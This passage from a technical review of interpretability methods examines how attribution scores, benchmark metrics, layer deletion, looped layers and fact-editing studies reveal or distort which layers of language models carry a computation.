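A search from the top would add the residual edges all the way down before adding any update except the tied one in layer 0, and would then add the updates from the bottom up. With a budget of 30 edges, the trace would contain all 25 residual edges and the updates from layers 0 to 4. The early layers would look like a core even though every update is an equally large term in the final stream. Early updates deserve some extra credit because later components can build on them, but the score doesn't measure whether they do.

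Real models can behave differently, because a late layer can add a larger vector to compensate for the growth of the stream. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is usually part of training, discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the updates shrink sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network and recover only in the last few layers. Yet skipping a late layer changed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early one, so relative size would be a misleading measure of importance in that model. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that the streams of standard models can grow up to 120 times larger than those of a design that controls their size.

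The evidence from Qwen is more favourable to s-Trace. Csordás and colleagues found that late updates in Qwen3-14B stay much steadier relative to the residual stream. The 80% figure for early edges comes from the base version of that model, so shrinking late scores probably don't explain the whole core. Llama-3.1-8B, another of Kervadec and colleagues' ten models, has the same sharp drop as its larger relative. If the bias is strong, Llama's core should lie noticeably earlier than Qwen's.

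A second possible bias comes from the backward search and doesn't depend on the size of the stream. When the search adds an attention edge in layer 20, it can reach edges at another token's position, but only those below layer 20. To reach higher edges at that position, it has to find another attention edge further up. Lower layers can therefore contribute edges from more token positions, even if all layers are equally important.

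Kervadec and colleagues also tried other scores, including the Euclidean norm, a version of proximity, and the cosine of the angle between an edge's vector and the node's. Scores based on size gave lower errors than those based on direction. But all of these scores compare an update with the node it enters, so they can all fall in late layers as the residual stream grows.

### From dense to sparse with a different score

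An earlier paper by the same group, *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), used the raw size of each vector, without dividing by the total at the node. It reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how concentrated the computation is.

| | Earlier paper | s-Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Size of the vector | Size relative to other edges into the node |
| Selection | Every connected edge above a threshold | Best edge first, up to a fixed budget |
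| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Average input | 20 words | 40 words |
| Error as the trace grows | Falls roughly in a straight line | Falls steeply, then slowly |
| Conclusion | Computation is generally dense | Sparsity is pervasive |

In the earlier paper, traces with 30% of the edges of OLMo2-7B recovered at most the top 20% of the probability mass. s-Trace recovered 40% to 60% with 1% of the edges. The s-Trace paper describes the method as giving an upper limit on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph. The size of the minimal core is also an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller core, possibly at a different depth.

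The raw score could have the opposite depth bias. In Llama 3.1 70B, updates grow with depth but more slowly than the stream, so raw size would favour late layers and relative size would favour early ones. Comparing the two papers doesn't settle this, because the earlier one doesn't report which layers its traces contain, and the later one changed the selection rule and the inputs as well as the score.

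Running both scores with the same search and the same budgets would isolate the effect of dividing by the node's total. Qwen3-32B would be a good model for this test because Csordás and colleagues found that its early layers contribute less, relative to the stream, than its late ones. If s-Trace still placed the core in Qwen3-32B's early layers, a growing stream couldn't be the reason.

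## Scoring circuits at every size and on models with known circuits

Kervadec and colleagues found that a trace's depth changes with its size. Most circuit studies still use only one size, although Kumar and colleagues' results for code models show that the choice of cut-off, such as 12 or 40 components, can matter a lot. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), instead tests each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and the ARC science questions.

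### One score for the whole curve

For each circuit, they compute a normalised faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. The empty circuit is the model with every component at its corrupted value. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, then f = (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

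Plotting f against the share of edges kept, k, gives a curve, and two areas summarise it:

- the circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f dk, the area under the curve, where higher is better;
- the circuit–model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

Mueller and colleagues approximate both by joining the measured points with straight lines. Here are two invented methods, with five sizes instead of ten:

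| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f for method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| f for method B | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.33 |

For method A, CPR is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.93, where each product is the width of a segment times its average height. Method B scores better than method A on CPR but worse on CMD. Its circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against that answer.

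The two scores also come from different circuits. Mueller and colleagues select edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the same method can produce two different depth profiles. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B, plain EAP is no better than random edges on CPR (0.26 against 0.28) but much better on CMD, where lower is better (0.15 against 0.72).

Integrating over k also gives small circuits very little weight. Sizes below 1% of the edges take up a hundredth of the axis, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing in that range would lose only about 0.01 on either score. Kong and colleagues' centres of gravity come from about 0.1% of the edges, and a near-perfect CMD is almost no evidence about circuits that small. Half of the axis lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%, so circuits that recover nothing until they contain the whole model still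 get a CPR of 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25, about the same as random edges.

To compare circuits of edges with circuits of whole components, the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so early components count for more than late ones. By the counting rule that gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges, the MLP block in layer 0 counts as 408 edges and the one in layer 11 as one. Mueller and colleagues split components into the individual entries of their output vectors, because one whole component can exceed the smallest circuit sizes, but an entry from the first MLP block still counts 408 times as much as an entry from the last. Comparing component circuits at equal benchmark size could therefore favour late layers.

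### Which methods score well

EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. The table gives results for indirect object identification, and its last column is from a test, described below, on a model that the researchers built a known circuit into.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Recovery of planted edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
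| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

A learned mask gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts them all together. Training rewards the masked model for matching the full model's output and penalises it for keeping edges. Its CPR is low because a circuit that matches the full model does not outperform it. The method needed too much memory for the larger models.

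Patching each edge separately measures its exact effect, yet this method scored far below the gradient estimates on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts. Also, a faithfulness test patches many edges together, and the effects of patching them one at a time may not predict the combined effect.

Information flow routes, the method from which Kervadec and colleagues developed s-Trace, did poorly on most tasks. It never uses the corrupted prompt, but the benchmark scores circuits entirely on the contrast between the clean and corrupted prompts. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well such traces reproduce ordinary text.

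In a shared task later that year, three teams submitted new methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner.

- Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several EAP variants and a learned mask. This gave the best CPR on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 2.43, but they ran it on only three of the eleven combinations of model and task.
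- Nikankin and colleagues drew bootstrap samples of the prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. They got some of the lowest CMDs, but on the coloured-object questions in Llama-3.1-8B theirs was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.
- Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the prompt to the output. On indirect object identification, their CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

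Some of the gains over EAP-IG are smaller than they look, because the submissions ran on a private test set, while the EAP-IG scores listed beside them match those Mueller and colleagues give for the public one. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B, EAP-IG's listed CPR is 1.63, but its score on the private set was 1.73. Nikankin and colleagues' 1.71 is slightly below that private-set score, and Mondorf and colleagues' 1.88 is above it.

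### Planting a circuit and looking for it

A faithfulness score can't show that a method has found the right edges, because nobody knows the right edges of a trained model. One solution is to build a model from a known algorithm using Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. But most of the compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and it uses only a small part of its capacity, so a search method that works on it may fail on a trained model.

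Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train transformers to contain a chosen circuit instead:

1. They assign each step of the algorithm to particular components of a new transformer.
2. They run the algorithm and the transformer on one input, replace the value of one step in both with its value from another input, and train the transformer to give the same output as the algorithm.
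3. They make the same kind of replacement in a component outside the circuit, and train the transformer to leave its output unchanged.

Earlier work used only the second kind of training, which can leave unassigned components in the circuit. For example, if the algorithm is 3x + 2, the assigned component might compute exactly that while two others add x and −x. The output is always right, because the two extra terms cancel, and replacing the assigned component's value has the intended effect. But patching either of the other two changes the answer, so they belong to the real circuit too. The third step penalises changes in the output caused by patching unassigned components.

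InterpBench contains 86 such models. One has six layers of four heads each and does a simplified version of indirect object identification, and the others carry out small programs. On the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, EAP-IG was a strong competitor to the edge-by-edge search of Conmy and colleagues, and plain EAP did poorly.

Mueller and colleagues trained their own version of the six-layer model. They measured recovery as the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The results, in the last column of the table above, hardly follow the faithfulness ranking. Information flow routes and EAP-IG both scored 0.71. Patching each edge, which had the lowest CMD on GPT-2 small, scored well below chance. A variant of EAP-IG that interpolates activations scored highest, at 0.81.

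The test used one small model, and even random scores averaged 0.44 over three draws, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.74 means little. The test does show that a method can rank most planted edges above the rest and still produce poor circuits in natural models. The reverse is harder to check because the true circuits in natural models are unknown.

Researchers could also use planted models to test depth profiles directly. The designer decides which layer does each step, so researchers could easily compare the centre of gravity of the recovered edges with the true one. But a method that recovers the right centre in a six-layer model could still fail in a large one. Gupta and colleagues found that their models' weights resemble those of ordinarily trained transformers much more than Tracr's do, but they made the comparison with other small transformers trained on the same toy tasks. Each of their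 models does one task, so it has little need to pack many features into the same directions, as large language models are thought to do.

The training also discourages backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, because its third step pushes every component outside the circuit to have no effect on the answer. Recovering the one intended circuit in such a model is easier than deciding between several overlapping ones.

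### Heads that work together

Researchers have studied GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification by hand, so it is another partial reference for checking attribution methods. Four of its heads (3 and 9 in layer 7, 6 and 10 in layer 8) keep later heads from attending to the repeated name. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that EAP drops some of these heads when it keeps about 6% of the edges.

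They attribute this to cooperation, since each of the four heads scores low on its own. Mueller and colleagues' analysis of the same heads adds some detail. Together the heads carry two signals, the position of the repeated name and its identity, and the logit difference is approximately

0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × identity signal

where each signal is 1 if it matches the prompt and −1 if the researcher has reversed it. Reversing the position signal alone therefore lowers the logit difference from about 2.8 to −1.2, and the model prefers the wrong name.

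Gu and colleagues address this by using EAP only for a rough first cut. With a generous threshold, EAP removes the edges that look least important, and a learned mask then prunes the rest down to the target size.

| Method, about 6% of edges kept | Accuracy | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Learned mask | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then learned mask | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

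The hybrid keeps all four heads and takes 46% less time than the mask alone, but it is slightly less accurate. The evidence covers one task in one model, and Gu and colleagues hadn't yet tuned the threshold. The first cut remains a weak point, since the mask can't restore an important edge if EAP scores it at zero because of a flat gradient.

A depth profile without these heads would have a misleading gap at layers 7 and 8, between the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that copy the other one. The average could easily hide this gap, because the profile's centre of gravity may barely move. The benchmark wouldn't reveal it either. EAP's CMD on this task is 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's, because circuits with up to 6% of the edges contribute so little to the total.

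### Equal scores at different depths

Two methods can both score perfectly at every circuit size and still give different depth profiles. Take a 24-layer model in which heads in layers 4, 8, 16 and 20 each add 0.5 to a signal, and the output is the total signal or 1, whichever is smaller. Any two of these heads produce the full output. If one method ranks the early heads first and another ranks the late heads first, both get a perfect score at every size.

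| Heads kept | Faithfulness, either method | Centre, early heads first | Centre, late heads first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Both methods have the same faithfulness curve, so both have a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. Their two-head circuits both reproduce the full model exactly, but the centres of these circuits are 12 layers apart. The four heads have equal effects, so tiny errors in their scores determine which two are kept when the circuit is limited to two heads.

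Removing the heads in layers 4 and 8 would leave the output at 1, which would reveal the second pair.

Reporting the range of depths among circuits that pass the same test would be more informative. Researchers could estimate this range by training a learned mask twice, once with an extra penalty on late edges and once with an extra penalty on early ones. If both masks reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with centres at layers 9 and 10, the depth would be well determined at that budget. If the centres were at layers 6 and 18 instead, faithfulness alone couldn't determine the depth.

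There are at least mild cases of this in natural models. Mueller and colleagues tried matching the identity signal to every combination of the four heads described above. Head 9 in layer 7 fitted with a mean squared error of 2.80, and head 10 in layer 8 with 2.82. The two fit almost equally well, but they are only one layer apart. It is still unknown how far apart the alternatives are for harder tasks in larger models.

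### Following one variable through the prompt

The benchmark's second track is about where a model represents a particular intermediate value. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the model first finds the position of the correct option, then retrieves the letter at that position. To test a location, they copy its activation from a donor question into a recipient question. Suppose the donor's correct option is the fourth, labelled D, and the recipient's options are labelled X, C, P and A. After the copy, the model should answer the recipient question with A if the location carries the position, or D if it carries the letter.

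Copying a whole vector transfers all the information in it, so the better methods learn a small set of directions and copy only those. At each layer, the benchmark tests a few token positions and keeps the best result. It then reports the average of these results across layers and the result for the best layer.

In Gemma 2 2B, the position of the right option appears in the middle layers at the token of the correct letter, then at the last token of the prompt. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, plotted the full depth profiles and found the same kind of shift from one token to the other on the coloured-object and ARC questions. Early layers gave the best results at the answer letter, and late layers at the last token. Accuracy was high through most of the network because one of the two tokens carried this information at each depth.

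The benchmark's average does not show this movement. Suppose the letter token scored 90% up to layer 12 and 30% after it, and the last token did the reverse. The better score at each layer would always be 90%, and the same would be true if the switch came at layer 4 or layer 20. A reader could easily take Muratore and Mathis's average of 94% for the answer letter in Gemma 2 2B to mean that nearly every layer does the same job.

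Accuracy for the letter is high in the earliest layers because the researchers use the right answer to choose which letter's token to patch, and that token's embedding contains the letter from the start. Patching it changes what later layers will copy once the model has picked that option, so the high accuracy doesn't mean that the model has already answered the question. Success at the last token of the last layer is equally uninformative, because the model produces its answer there.

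The choice of donor can also give a misleading depth. In tests on two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the carried 1 seemed to emerge in the middle layers at the last token. The donors in these tests differed from the recipients in whether the units digits produced a carry. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 21 + 60 = 81 doesn't, but the tens digit of the answer changes too. When Mueller and colleagues drew donors at random, so that the carry and the tens digit no longer changed together, the result disappeared, which suggests that the middle layers probably represented the tens digit.

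Muratore and Mathis add that other sets of directions may also pass the test, and that a set that passes may change the output by a route unrelated to the variable. One of their experiments suggests that a model can have more than one route for the same variable. They learned directions at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B for the position of the right option, using questions with capital letters as labels, and then relabelled the options. With lowercase letters in both questions, the recipient followed the donor every time. When the recipient's options were numbered 1 to 4, it did so in only 45% to 49% of cases, compared with about 32% without any patch, although the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. They conclude that prompts with digits don't rely on these directions alone, so the directions found at layer 17 account for at most part of how the model answers the same questions with digits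 as labels.

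## Removing, repeating and editing whole layers

Deleting a whole layer is the simplest way to test whether a model depends on it. The researcher skips layer 12, for example, so the residual stream passes unchanged from layer 11 to layer 13, and measures how much worse the output gets. Unlike most circuit searches, this requires no corrupted prompt and no cut-off for which edges to keep. But the damage from deleting a layer differs from the layer's attribution score, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about how deep in the model the important layers are.

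### Deleting one layer at a time

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 13 before layer 12. On ordinary text, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions.

This range presumably covers layers away from the two ends, because deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations give the same result in either order. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported a similar deletion test in which only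 the first layer was crucial.

A model may tolerate the removal of any one middle layer but not of all of them, as Wang and colleagues showed by removing MLP blocks from GPT-2 small. The effect of larger deletions depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but harmed its performance in mathematics.

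Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference to explain why the first and last layers are fragile and the middle layers are robust. They support this proposal with measurements on 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join pieces of words and names into units | Deletion is most harmful, and attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
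| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features of meaning | Probes for the meaning of a word in context work best near the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | From the middle, peaking at about 85% | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last 10% | Eliminate unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

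The type of evidence varies by stage. Deleting layers provides evidence for the first stage, but evidence for the second comes largely from probes, which show only that information is readable. For the last two, Lad and colleagues classify neurons by their output weights, without testing what each neuron does on a given prompt. They say the boundaries between stages are approximate, several stages may overlap within a layer, and single tokens may not follow the average pattern.

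They also tested the last stage by choosing blocks of five layers and running each layer twice in a row, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident, which is consistent with the sharpening hypothesis. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

### What the second half of the network does

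Csordás and colleagues skipped layers to find out how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K. For each pair of layers, they calculated

effect of layer s on layer l = ‖change in l's output when the model skips s‖ / ‖l's normal output‖

and took the largest value over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added to the stream. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, although it mattered about as much for predicting the current token.

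They then skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The effect on later predictions must shrink somewhat in higher layers, because a vector that layer 75 adds at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the few layers above it. But layer 45 has more than 30 layers above it, so this can't explain the sharp drop around the middle.

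Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the first half of a model build on each other's results, while layers in the second half separately refine the prediction for the current token. A late layer can therefore be necessary for a correct answer even if no other layer uses what it computes.

If a model solved problems step by step through its layers, harder problems should need later layers. To test this, the researchers computed a depth score:

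d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

This score is the same centre of gravity, except that e_l is the effect of skipping layer l rather than its attribution. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Another experiment used individual arithmetic prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average at each layer. All the numbers stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, whereas a model working step by step would need the numbers for the last step longest.

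The depth score comes from only 20 examples per difficulty level, and the average can stay stable while the distribution around it changes. The pattern may also depend on training. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly did not.

A comparison of two Qwen2.5 models suggests that adding layers may only spread the same computation across more of them. When linear maps were trained to predict the 14-billion-parameter model's activations from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

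Later studies also find that the training method affects how much a model uses its late layers. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one grown during training by duplicating its middle blocks, and with others that run one block repeatedly. The grown and looped models relied substantially more on their late layers than the ordinary model did. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), the model learned how many times to run each layer, with no penalty for extra passes, and it consistently ran later layers more often than earlier ones. This suggests that late layers do useful work, though the extra passes might only refine the current prediction.

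In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) find that reasoning depends most on the middle layers. They use changes in the size of attention heads' outputs to sort the heads into those that combine information and those that preserve it. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, removing combining heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing preserving heads reduced it least.

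This doesn't contradict Lad and colleagues' finding that the middle layers are robust, because most tokens in ordinary text require no multi-step reasoning. A deletion that spoils one step in a calculation barely changes the average over a million tokens. It is less clear that the combining heads matter because they combine information. Heads at that depth might be important for other reasons, so random heads from the same middle layers would be a better control.

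### Why removal and attribution can disagree

Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the logit difference through its direct edge to the output. When the layer is deleted, later heads add 2 more than usual. The direct edge then has an attribution of 3, but deleting the layer lowers the logit difference by only 1.

A gradient captures this compensation only if small changes trigger it. If later heads offset two thirds of any change in layer 10, however small, the gradient at layer 10 includes their response and the layer as a whole gets a score of 1. If they respond only to large changes, the gradient computed on the clean run misses their response and the score stays at 3.

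A small loss after deletion can also mean that another layer was already doing the same work, or that the deleted layer did little. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness they found to several overlapping paths, but their deletion results can't separate these explanations. Csordás and colleagues' pairwise measurements show how much later layers change, but not whether the change helps restore the prediction. Comparing each later layer's contribution to the right answer before and after the deletion would be more informative.

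Deleting a layer can also do damage that has little to do with the information in it, because later layers then receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and may process it badly. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts a token into the form that the rest of the network uses. Without the first layer, later layers can't identify the current token, and the residual stream is far outside its usual range. Attribution between two similar prompts largely avoids this problem because both runs use intact layers.

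Early layers also process the words of every prompt, so their removal harms every task. This invented example gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after deleting one layer of a 24-layer model:

| Deleted layer | Loss on addition | Loss on grammar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 88 | −3 |
| 12 | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| 23 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The raw losses suggest that the model does addition in layer 0, but the differences suggest layer 12. Attribution gives layer 0 a score of zero if the layer treats the clean and corrupted prompts identically, even though the model can't do addition without that layer.

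### Choosing an answer and writing one

The importance of a layer can also depend on whether the model has to write out its answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU in three ways:

| Test | How it scores the model | Layers whose removal does most harm |
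|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the options | Compares the probabilities of the given answers | The earliest |
| Likelihood of a continuation | Measures the probability of the continuation, token by token | The earliest |
| Generation | Has the model write until it reaches a final answer | Middle and late layers also matter |

Comparing the probabilities of fixed answer options hides some of the damage. Suppose the model normally gives the right letter, B, a probability of 0.7 and each wrong letter 0.1. After a deletion, it gives B 0.2, each wrong letter 0.05 and an irrelevant word 0.65. B is still more likely than the other letters, so the likelihood test counts the answer as correct, but if the model has to write its answer, it will probably write the irrelevant word.

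Errors also accumulate in a long answer. If a damaged model has a 99% chance of writing each token acceptably, independently of the others, it has a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake. The models in Lad and colleagues' experiments kept 72% to 95% of their top predictions, but their long solutions could still be seriously damaged. Not every changed token is an error, but one wrong digit can make the rest of a solution wrong.

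Song and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that knowledge and retrieval depend on early layers, while reasoning needs deeper ones. But they also scored different tasks in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting one of the first few layers reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points on retrieving a value by its key, and by up to 30 points on choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both tests were scored using likelihoods, while the main evidence for deeper layers comes from GSM8K, which required the model to generate a solution.

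One mathematics test, MathQA, did use likelihoods. Deleting layers lowered scores on it by at most 6 to 8 points, and the losses extended from the early layers into the middle. This gives some support to a difference between tasks, but the effects were much smaller than in the generated answers. Deleting late layers and having the model copy out a long passage would help to separate the effect of the task from that of answer length. If copying suffered as much as mathematics, length would be the likelier cause.

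The GSM8K results don't point to one depth either. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Removing certain single heads in layer 35 lowered it by about 60 points, so Song and colleagues call them reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the model's last layer, and those heads could be needed to produce any coherent text.

The Llama results also fit poorly with the claim that reasoning relies on deep layers. On GSM8K, both Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from a DeepSeek reasoning model (trained on that model's output) were highly sensitive to the removal of early and middle layers. The distilled version was slightly more robust to deletions in its deeper layers.

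### Longer reasoning and the attention cache

An ordinary language model has a larger inference budget when it writes a long solution, because each new token requires another pass through the layers. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares each layer's activations when a model answers quickly and when it reasons first. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the activations stayed similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. The paper concludes that retrieval occurs mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher layers.

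Similarity is weak evidence for this conclusion because a small difference in an early layer remains in the residual stream, and later layers can amplify it. The activations may therefore diverge clearly only in layers after the one that caused the difference. Copying activations from slow runs into fast ones would test whether the later layers change the answer.

Long reasoning also takes a lot of memory, because the model stores attention keys and values for every earlier token in the KV cache. In *ReasonAlloc*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this cache each layer needs. At each step, they sorted the earlier tokens by attention weight and counted how many it took to reach 93% of the total weight. They then divided each layer's count by the sum over all layers to get its share of the demand.

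They profiled three reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled into Llama and Qwen models, using math and programming problems and questions about long texts. Demand was high in the early layers and lower and uneven in the middle, then rose again near the output. They compared profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much demand would have to move between layers, and how far, to turn one profile into the other. The distance was 0.0132 between tasks and 0.0503 between architectures, nearly four times as large.

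Three models are too few to separate the effect of architecture from that of size or pretraining data. Liu and colleagues also suggest that distillation may have taught each model a standard way of reasoning that it uses for every task. The finding might not hold for models trained differently.

Cache demand measures how widely a layer spreads its attention, and it can rank heads in the opposite order from attribution. A head that puts 95% of its attention on "Mary" and copies that name to the output has a demand of one token, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and has no effect on the answer has a demand of 93. The measure also leaves out the content of the values and everything that MLP blocks do. Similar demand on two tasks therefore doesn't imply that the same layers carry both.

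### Layers that run more than once

Accordion, a model that Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, has an adjustable inference budget within each pass. It has 24 layers, and layers 7 to 18 can run twice. The user chooses one of five budgets, and each layer completes both of its runs before the next layer starts. Numbering the layers from 1, the sequence looks like this:

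| Extra runs | Layers that run twice | Total runs | Position of layer 19 in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24 | 19th |
| 3 | 7–9 | 27 | 22nd |
| 6 | 7–12 | 30 | 25th |
| 9 | 7–15 | 33 | 28th |
| 12 | 7–18 | 36 | 31st |

The layers stay in order, so layer 19 always comes after layer 18. But we can no longer tell from its number how many layer runs come before it. There are 18 with the smallest budget and 30 with the largest.

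Running layers a second time improves the answers. In the main 6-billion-parameter model, the largest budget raised the average score over 37 tasks by about 3 percentage points, and the middle budget achieved 89% of that gain. A depth profile should therefore score a layer's first and second runs separately, so that the two scores can't cancel out.

Many looped models instead repeat a whole block of layers, so a layer's number no longer shows when it runs. With three layers and two loops, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Layer 1 runs both before and after layer 3, so finding that a task depends on layer 1 doesn't establish that the model does the task early. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore counts each run of a layer as a "virtual layer". It finds that every loop goes through stages like those in the full depth of an ordinary model. A profile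 by physical layer could therefore look normal without showing which loop produced the answer.

Virtual layers restore the order, but two models can still have made different progress on a task at the same virtual depth. *Inside the Loop* (2026) compares a four-layer block repeated eight times with an ordinary 32-layer model, on a puzzle that requires following eight links in a chain. The looped model's intermediate answers became readable one after another across the loops. In the ordinary model, which solved the puzzle only with a lower learning rate or extra supervision, they all became readable in the final layers.

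A looped block can progress at different rates on different inputs, even though every loop uses the same weights. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow a path through a graph in eight loops. The readout advanced about one node per loop on some inputs and about two on others. At loop 4, it could therefore be at the fourth node of one path and the eighth of another.

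### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers often look for the layers that carry a fact so that they can change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that seem to store a fact are the best ones to edit. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

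To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

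They edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at nine layers and scored its success by how far it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase. They then fitted three statistical models to predict this success, one from the choice of layer, one from the tracing effect and one from both:

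| Information used to predict success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, edits tended to be slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. Researchers usually edit facts in layers 4 to 9, and edits there worked even for the many facts that tracing located in other layers.

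These numbers may overstate how much the choice of layer matters in general. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. Most of the variance that the layer explains probably comes from the difference between layer 28 and the other eight. Success varied little among those eight, so there was little for tracing to predict. The result is strong evidence that ROME can edit a fact at almost any layer, but a less powerful editing method would be a fairer test of whether tracing can identify the better layers.

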